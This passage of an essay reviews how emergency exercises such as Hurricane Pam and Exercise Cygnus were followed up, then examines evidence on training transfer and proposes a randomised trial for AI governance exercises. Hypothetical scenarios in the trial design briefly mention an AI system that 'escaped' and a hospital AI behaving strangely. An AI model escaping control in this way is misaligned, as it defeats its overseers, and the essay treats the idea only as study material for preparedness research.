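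The Senate committee credited the Pam exercise with improving the response to Katrina. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, copied the draft plan for its staff two days before the storm, and the medical centres came from Pam's workshops. But the committee concluded that officials had done too little to act on the plans. PBS (2006) reports that a House of Representatives inquiry also found the lessons only partly implemented.

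In June 2020, months into the pandemic, eight of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus had been fully addressed, six had been partly addressed and eight were still in progress, according to a government tally published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The Inquiry concluded that exercise reports had become "an end in themselves" and that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on past exercises.

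That conclusion is probably right about hospitals and care homes, but completing all 22 lessons would still have left a large gap, because following up findings cannot make up for a question that the designers left out. Cygnus began in the seventh week of its pandemic, so nobody practised stopping the disease from spreading. A smaller exercise that February, Alice, had dealt with a coronavirus, and its players had discussed quarantine and asked how South Korea had contained an outbreak. The Inquiry found that no one in the health ministry or its public health agency had considered the two exercises together and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

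### Why organisations don't act on findings

Hurricane Pam's planners had scheduled another session for September 2004, but FEMA could not find $15,000 for participants' travel, though it spent more than $1.5 million on the project overall. The session on transport did not take place until late July 2005, when participants judged that planning for buses and passengers was less than 10% complete. *Hurricane Pam* also criticises Louisiana for not considering paying the difference itself. A sponsor can avoid such delays by setting aside money for follow-up before the exercise begins.

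Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that Senator Susan Collins complained that funding cuts had removed a simulated evacuation before the storm from the exercise. FEMA witnesses said that other studies and plans already covered evacuation, so the cut may have been a sensible use of a small budget. But the people who made it had to rely on plans that the exercise then didn't test.

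In Britain the shortage was mostly of staff. In August 2017 a senior official warned that the health department had not committed enough people to the Cygnus programme. Planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union later took staff away from it. Ministers told the Inquiry that this planning also helped in the pandemic, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra people. The Inquiry found that the programme would have missed its deadline even without the no-deal planning.

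Findings may go unaddressed when nobody is responsible for acting on them. Exercise Alice produced 12 actions, and the health department assigned none of them to anybody. After Exercise Cygnus there was a board, but it did not meet for a year from November 2018, and the committee of ministers above it never met again after February 2017. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that he had found the board's existence reassuring. An inactive board can therefore be worse than no board, because a minister who sees that nobody is responsible may appoint someone.

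**Staff turnover.** One lesson from Cygnus was that participants relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the plans. Their successors would not have those memories or the habit of consulting plans. The Inquiry recommends a single online archive of exercise reports, but this will only help people who already know they need a report. A cheaper addition would be to have each new action owner sign for the unfinished actions when they take the job.

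Secrecy kept the findings of Cygnus and Alice from people who would have to act on them. Only eight of the 42 local emergency partnerships took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020, and it first heard of Alice in 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning. Councils also have major responsibilities for social care, one of the weakest areas in Cygnus. AI companies that keep their exercises private similarly risk withholding findings from the cloud providers and hospitals that depend on them.

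**Embarrassment** is the hardest cause to document, because few officials write down that they are burying a report. Writing as an outsider in *Pandemic Exercises*, Eric Holdeman, a former emergency director for King County in Washington State, guesses that British leaders kept Cygnus quiet because it exposed a weakness they had no answer for. The Inquiry found firmer but less direct evidence. When ministers discussed pandemic flu four months after Cygnus, nobody mentioned its main conclusion, that the country's plans were not good enough. The Inquiry also found that officials used jargon and euphemism to disguise unfinished tasks.

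AI exercises can easily produce embarrassing findings. In the FlowGPT sessions, a government had funded an AI company. If such a government sponsored an exercise and its officials trusted the company too readily, the after-action report would criticise the people who commissioned it. Organisers should agree in writing, before play begins, that the report will also go to someone who doesn't answer to the sponsor, such as an auditor or a parliamentary committee.

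### A plan that worked, and how little researchers measure

Health services in Manchester avoided most of these problems in 2017. In March they held two exercises on a new plan for sharing casualties among hospitals. One was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders. In the other, staff handled 187 imaginary casualties in real time. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and responders used the plan.

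Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 of the responders to the attack for *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*. Some said that staff had fixed faults after the exercises, including problems with supplying blood, and that the fixes saved lives. The timing probably helped, because the plan was still a draft that officials could change without admitting that an approved policy had failed, and because few people had time to leave or forget in two months.

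Most of the study's evidence comes from responders' own accounts, although the study describes it as strong and objective. Among the 86 survey respondents, those who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared by their training. However, they did not rate their own performance in the emergency clearly higher than non-participants rated theirs, and 17 of the 18 main comparisons showed no clear difference. The exercises may have helped more than these results suggest, because untrained staff could follow colleagues who knew the plan. Of those who had attended the real-time exercise, 86% said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 38% for the tabletop exercise. Only 13 people answered about the tabletop exercise, and some had attended both, but the gap still matters for organisers who rely on discussion alone.

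Even evidence of this kind is rare. Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues reviewed 86 studies in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (2017). Participants generally knew more and felt more confident straight after an exercise, but only a few studies reported longer-term effects on how people did their jobs or responded to a real emergency. The most commonly reported organisational benefits were finding gaps in plans, which Cygnus did very well, and giving people a chance to share lessons.

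Later research has not filled the gap. Most of the 15 studies that Chambers and colleagues examined described a single exercise, and they relied heavily on participant surveys and the designers' own reflections. One study surveyed participants again after six months. Another described a conference where agencies agreed on a regional improvement plan, which is closer to organisational change but still only a plan. Chambers and colleagues wanted advice on design and excluded studies that reported only outcomes, so their review cannot establish how often researchers measure change.

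Public records in Europe are also limited. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness* (2026) maps what European health authorities have documented about their readiness. Of 21 observations about exercises and learning, seven included a completed exercise and one included evidence from a real event.

### What an outsider should ask for

Journalists, legislators and customers usually cannot watch an exercise, but they can ask for the list of actions that followed it. That list should include proposals the organisation rejected, with reasons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends that, unless national security prevents it, governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six months that names who will do what.

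Each action needs its original completion date as well as its current one. The Cygnus programme was due to finish in early 2018, but that April ministers set out another year of work. A reader who saw only the newest date would have thought the programme was on time. Totals can mislead too, because eight finished lessons out of 22 may look like steady progress even if expanding social care isn't one of them. An outsider should ask which unfinished action would lead to the most deaths or financial losses if the emergency came tomorrow.

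Organisations also decide for themselves when an action is finished. By June 2025 the UK Government (2025) was publishing updates on the Inquiry's recommendations and had marked the one about regular preparedness reports as closed. Publishing updates is an improvement on what followed Cygnus. But Markson (2025) explains in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that ministers had avoided creating the independent body that the Inquiry's chair called her most important recommendation. Outsiders should therefore ask what evidence supports marking a recommendation as closed.

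The best evidence of a fix is a repeat exercise that recreates the original failure with different staff. The Inquiry wants a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, which is too slow for AI, where scenarios go out of date much sooner. A frontier developer could repeat its most important test every year, and again before it deploys a much more capable model. A company can complete every action on its list while the engineer's login still doesn't work, so if it publishes only one thing, it should be the result of that repeat.

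## Measuring whether training changes later decisions

Repeating an exercise can show that an organisation has fixed a fault, but not that participants now make better decisions elsewhere. In 1959 the training researcher Donald Kirkpatrick proposed four levels for judging a course, which evaluators still use. The first, reaction, is whether participants liked the course and found it useful. The second, learning, is whether they know, believe or can do something new at the end. The third, behaviour, is whether they act differently at work. The fourth, organisational outcome, is whether their employer gets better results, such as fewer accidents.

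Good results at one level do not reliably predict good results at the next. George Alliger and colleagues pooled studies of training in 1997 and found that how well trainees used a course at work had a correlation of only 0.07 with how much they enjoyed it, and 0.18 with how useful they thought it was.

### What the AI exercises have measured

Much of what organisers have published about AI exercises describes what they did or how players reacted. Girven's totals of sessions and player hours show how much RAND has done. Smith and colleagues and Shamir and colleagues report what players discussed. This suits the aim of finding gaps in government but doesn't show that the players changed. RAND still says that its games help people refine how they make decisions in a crisis, which is at least a claim that players learn. The officers who faced an AI Russia filled in evaluations afterwards, but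 Wolfe's game tested the AI's performance rather than theirs.

Some players say a game changed their minds. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a three-hour game in September 2025 for 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement, who played governments, AI companies, farming businesses and campaigners. One participant left believing that the movement's chance to influence the future was closing quickly. This counts as learning in Kirkpatrick's sense, but nobody tested whether the new belief was more accurate than the old one or how long it lasted.

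The facilitators of Intelligence Rising report large changes in players' beliefs, based on impressions from talking to players during and just after games. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players became more willing to discuss AI that transforms society, paid more attention to cybersecurity and computing power, and saw how other people's goals could defeat a well-meant plan. CSER says the team surveys players before and after a game and would publish the results "shortly", and the 2025 study said a separate analysis of surveys and interviews would follow. Neither appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the best documented strategy game about AI still seems to have no published measure of what players learn.

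No published study of an AI governance exercise seems to have measured behaviour at work. CISA's playbook comes closest to an organisational outcome, which would be a faster or better response to a real incident, but it is only a document.

### Near and far transfer

Transfer is near when the later situation closely resembles the training, and far when it differs in subject, setting or time. An engineer who rehearses a pause and later pauses the same model from the same screen needs only near transfer. A minister who plays in the FlowGPT cabinet would need far transfer to use its lessons a year later on a faulty AI system that assesses benefit claims. The lesson about not relying on the developer's own risk assessment still applies, but the new problem involves no hackers and may not remind the minister of the exercise.

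Timothy Baldwin and Kevin Ford reviewed the research in 1988 and grouped the influences on transfer into the trainee, the design of the training and the workplace. People apply more of what they learned when the training shares important features with the job. Varied examples, general principles and case comparisons also help. Baldwin and Ford warned that much of the research on design had tested students on simple memory or movement tasks, which are very different from advising a president.

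Blume, Ford, Baldwin and Huang pooled 89 studies in 2010. Trainees used more of their training on the job if they were able, conscientious and motivated, and if their workplace supported them. Motivation and support were more strongly linked to use of the training for open skills such as leadership, where trainees choose how to apply what they learned, than for closed skills such as using a computer program. Handling an AI crisis is mostly an open skill, so a participant's manager may strongly influence whether the training is useful.

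Those correlations were also higher when the same person reported both support and transfer at the same time. An enthusiastic trainee probably rates everything on the form highly. An evaluation of an AI exercise should therefore not rely on asking participants whether they now behave differently.

In 2005, Paul Taylor, Darlene Russ-Eft and Daniel Chan pooled 117 studies of courses in which trainees watch somebody demonstrate a skill and then practise it. The effects were largest on learning, smaller on behaviour at work and smallest on organisational results. Trainees applied more of what they learned at work when their superiors had also taken the training and when they practised on scenarios they had made up themselves. These findings suggest that an organiser could improve an exercise at little cost by inviting participants' directors to an earlier session and asking each participant to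 bring an inject from their own department.

People also need a chance to use what they learned. In 1992 Ford and colleagues followed up graduates of a U.S. Air Force technical course after four months and found large differences in how many of the trained tasks they had had a chance to perform. Supervisors' attitudes explained some of these differences. Few officials will face a major AI crisis in the months after an exercise, but many will buy software or read a supplier's safety claims, and a manager can ask them to practise what they learned on that work.

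Skills fade without practice. Winfred Arthur and colleagues found in 1998 that after more than a year without use, average performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower than at the end of training. A typical trainee would then do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished. Skill at mental tasks faded more than skill at physical ones. In 2019 Blume, Ford and two colleagues added that transfer, meaning the use of what was learned in training, changes with each attempt, because people keep, adapt or drop a skill depending on how it went last time. A single follow-up survey can therefore miss that somebody tried a skill once and gave it up.

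### Evidence from hospitals and airlines

Medicine has much better evidence on simulation than AI governance does. In 2011 David Cook and colleagues pooled 609 studies of simulation training for health professionals, most of which compared it with no training. Simulation improved knowledge by 1.2 standard deviations, behaviour with patients by about 0.8 and results for patients by 0.5. As in Taylor's analysis, the effects were smaller on the measures that matter most.

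In one of the strongest trials of team training, Annemarie Fransen and colleagues randomly assigned 24 Dutch maternity units to a day of simulation training or to none. More than six months later, they staged unannounced mock emergencies in the delivery rooms, and independent experts scored videos of them. Trained teams used the correct procedures 83% of the time, compared with 46% for untrained teams. This is good evidence that a day of training can still affect what a team does six months later.

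The course looked like a clear success in the mock emergencies, but the results for patients were less encouraging. In the year after the training, the overall complication rate among almost 29,000 women was the same in both groups. Injuries from births in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck fell by about half in the trained units, but the researchers examined several outcomes and this result only just reached statistical significance. Trained units also used invasive treatment for severe bleeding more often, which might mean better care or unnecessary procedures.

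Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, but the practice can be too predictable. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from their regular training. The pilots responded well and consistently when each emergency came in the usual way, but their responses were worse and varied widely when it came as a surprise. They had practised the response many times but had seldom had to recognise the problem first. In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues gave one group of pilots predictable practice and another group varied, unpredictable practice. The second group did better in a surprise test, though the experiment had only 20 pilots.

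Researchers can run such trials because the events are common enough to count and the results are soon clear. A maternity unit may have several births a year in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck. Staff have agreed methods for freeing the baby and know within minutes whether a method has worked. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people develop reliable intuition only where situations follow regular patterns and feedback is quick and clear.

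It is usually hard to measure whether training improves later AI governance decisions, partly because serious crises are rare. Suppose researchers trained 20 agencies and left 20 untrained, and each agency had a 5% chance of a serious AI crisis in a given year. They could expect one crisis a year in each group, which is far too few to compare. Experts might also disagree about how well an agency had handled a crisis, and the effects of a new law may take years to appear.

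Pausing a model is an exception, because a company can measure how long the pause takes and repeat the test every few months, much as the Dutch researchers did. Exercises for ministers and senior officials need a different kind of test.

### A trial for exercises with officials

The comparison group should get a briefing, because many kinds of session about AI risk can change people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the danger and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. Soares co-wrote the book under discussion, and the study had no comparison group of people who didn't attend.

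*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, and stories about identifiable victims increased it more than statistical ones did. If an exercise changes beliefs no more than a talk or a story does, the organiser could save months of design work by using one of those instead.

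Governments can run trials like this. The UK Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy* (2025) reports on a five-day course in July 2025 that prepared civil servants to teach evaluation methods. The task force randomly gave places to 63 of 118 people and put the other 55 on a waiting list for November. This design is easier to justify to a ministry because it only delays the training for the waiting group. The task force measured the results at the end of the course, but a second test in October, before the waiting group's course, could have shown whether the gains lasted.

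A trial of an AI exercise could work like this:

1. Recruit 24 groups of 12 officials for "a two-hour session on AI crises" before anyone knows which kind of session they will get. Otherwise people who like games will choose the game.
2. Draw lots. Half the groups play the exercise. The other half get a briefing of the same length, with the same facts and experts and time for questions.
3. Three months later, give everyone the same unseen decision problem, to answer alone in 40 minutes under supervision.
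4. Remove names and any mention of the session, then have two specialists score each answer without knowing who did what.
5. Compare the groups as the draw created them, keeping people who left early in the group they started in.

The unseen problem should test the same principles as the exercise in a different setting. If the exercise was about cyberattacks, the problem might involve a hospital's AI system that has started ordering unusual quantities of medicine. The supplier says a harmless update is the cause, and an official has until five o'clock to decide whether to switch the system off.

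Specialists may disagree about the right decision, so they should score how carefully each person reached it. Somebody who did not design the exercise could list ten things to look for, each worth two points, such as naming who has the authority to stop the system, seeking evidence that doesn't come from the supplier, allowing for a false alarm and protecting patients who depend on the orders. If scores have a standard deviation of four points, an effect of 0.5 standard deviations is two points, the equivalent of one more item on the list.

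If participants learned separately, each arm of the trial would need about 63 people (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5²) to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. A small correction raises this to 64.

But the 12 people in a session share a facilitator and hear the same arguments, so their scores will be somewhat alike. If differences between sessions account for a tenth of the variation in scores, the within-session correlation is 0.1, and the organisers have to multiply the sample by the design effect, 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.1. Each arm then needs about 135 people, which takes 12 sessions because 11 would hold only 132.

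| Effect (standard deviations) | Within-session correlation | People needed per arm | Sessions of 12 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 64 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 135 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 205 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 370 | 31 |

If a fifth of the participants don't answer the problem three months later, the plan needs 13 sessions per arm instead of 12. Adding sessions helps more than making them bigger. With 24 people in each session, the organisers would still need nine sessions per arm, which means 216 people per arm instead of 144.

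RAND ran 52 sessions in about a year, so a trial of 24 or 26 sessions is feasible for a large organisation. The bigger risk is that the true effect is smaller than 0.5 standard deviations. In 2012, Cook and colleagues found that simulation improved knowledge by only about 0.3 standard deviations more than other kinds of teaching. Detecting an effect of that size would take 62 sessions in total, so several organisations would probably have to pool their results.

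A written answer shows what people can do when asked, so it still tests learning. To measure behaviour, the organisers could arrange with heads of department to send each participant's office an unannounced message, marked as an exercise, about an AI tool acting strangely. They would record whether the message reached somebody who could act, and how long that took.

### When people learn the wrong thing

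Participants may become more confident without getting better at the task. Theresa Marteau and colleagues found in 1990 that hospital staff with more experience of resuscitation were more confident but no more skilled, because nobody had given them feedback. In the Evaluation Task Force's trial, the course raised confidence by about one point on a five-point scale, while its effect on knowledge was too small to distinguish from chance. The added confidence may have been justified, since the participants already knew the subject and were practising how to teach it. An organiser who measured only confidence could not have told whether it was justified.

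The trial above can detect false confidence if participants predict their own scores. Suppose both groups average 11 out of 20, but the exercise group predicted 15 and the briefing group 12. The exercise group would then be three points more confident than the briefing group but no more skilled. A facilitator could respond by using the debrief to show players which problems they missed.

An exercise can also leave people with a fixed idea of the next crisis. In every run of the Sentient Futures game, the United States and China ended up close to war. The organisers say the game is not a prediction, yet they use it to advise the movement on how to prepare for geopolitical stress. They adapted it from the AI Futures Project's exercise, which centres on a race between the two countries. The repeated ending is therefore weak evidence of how likely a war is, but someone who has seen it twice may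 still find other futures harder to imagine.

To detect this, the organisers can add a short second problem in which the explanation from the exercise fits at first but is wrong. If the exercise was about an AI system that escaped, the second problem might look like another escape but turn out to be an employee testing software without permission. The scorers count how many people in each group ask for evidence that could rule out an escape. If fewer people ask in the exercise group, the exercise has narrowed their thinking. The designers should then vary the cause from one session to the next, as Landman's group did with pilots.

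Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the facilitators of Intelligence Rising became more accepting over the years of China winning an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. One of their reasons, that losing a race is better than a global catastrophe, doesn't depend on the game. But they had also watched players, most of them Western, portray China as careful about safety, and may have drawn a doubtful lesson about the real country from this. Organisers can check for this kind of error by asking players to support anything they now believe about a real government with a reason from outside the game.

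Games about an AI race could also make racing seem normal. In a 2004 study, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play the same game of cooperation or betrayal under two names. About two-thirds cooperated when it was called the "Community Game", but only about a third did when it was called the "Wall Street Game". People who play an "AI race" game may similarly learn that everyone expects them to compete. Experience with these games can also have the opposite effect. The Intelligence Rising facilitators became more worried about races the more games they ran.

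Organisers could ask participants before the session and again three months later how many out of 100 companies would keep a promise to pause. A lower answer the second time may not be harmful, because such promises may be fragile. A better test is to have a rival in the unseen problem offer to delay a release and accept inspections. Participants who reject the offer after examining its terms may have good reasons. But if the exercise group dismisses the offer without reading the terms more often than the briefing group does, the game has taught its players to race.
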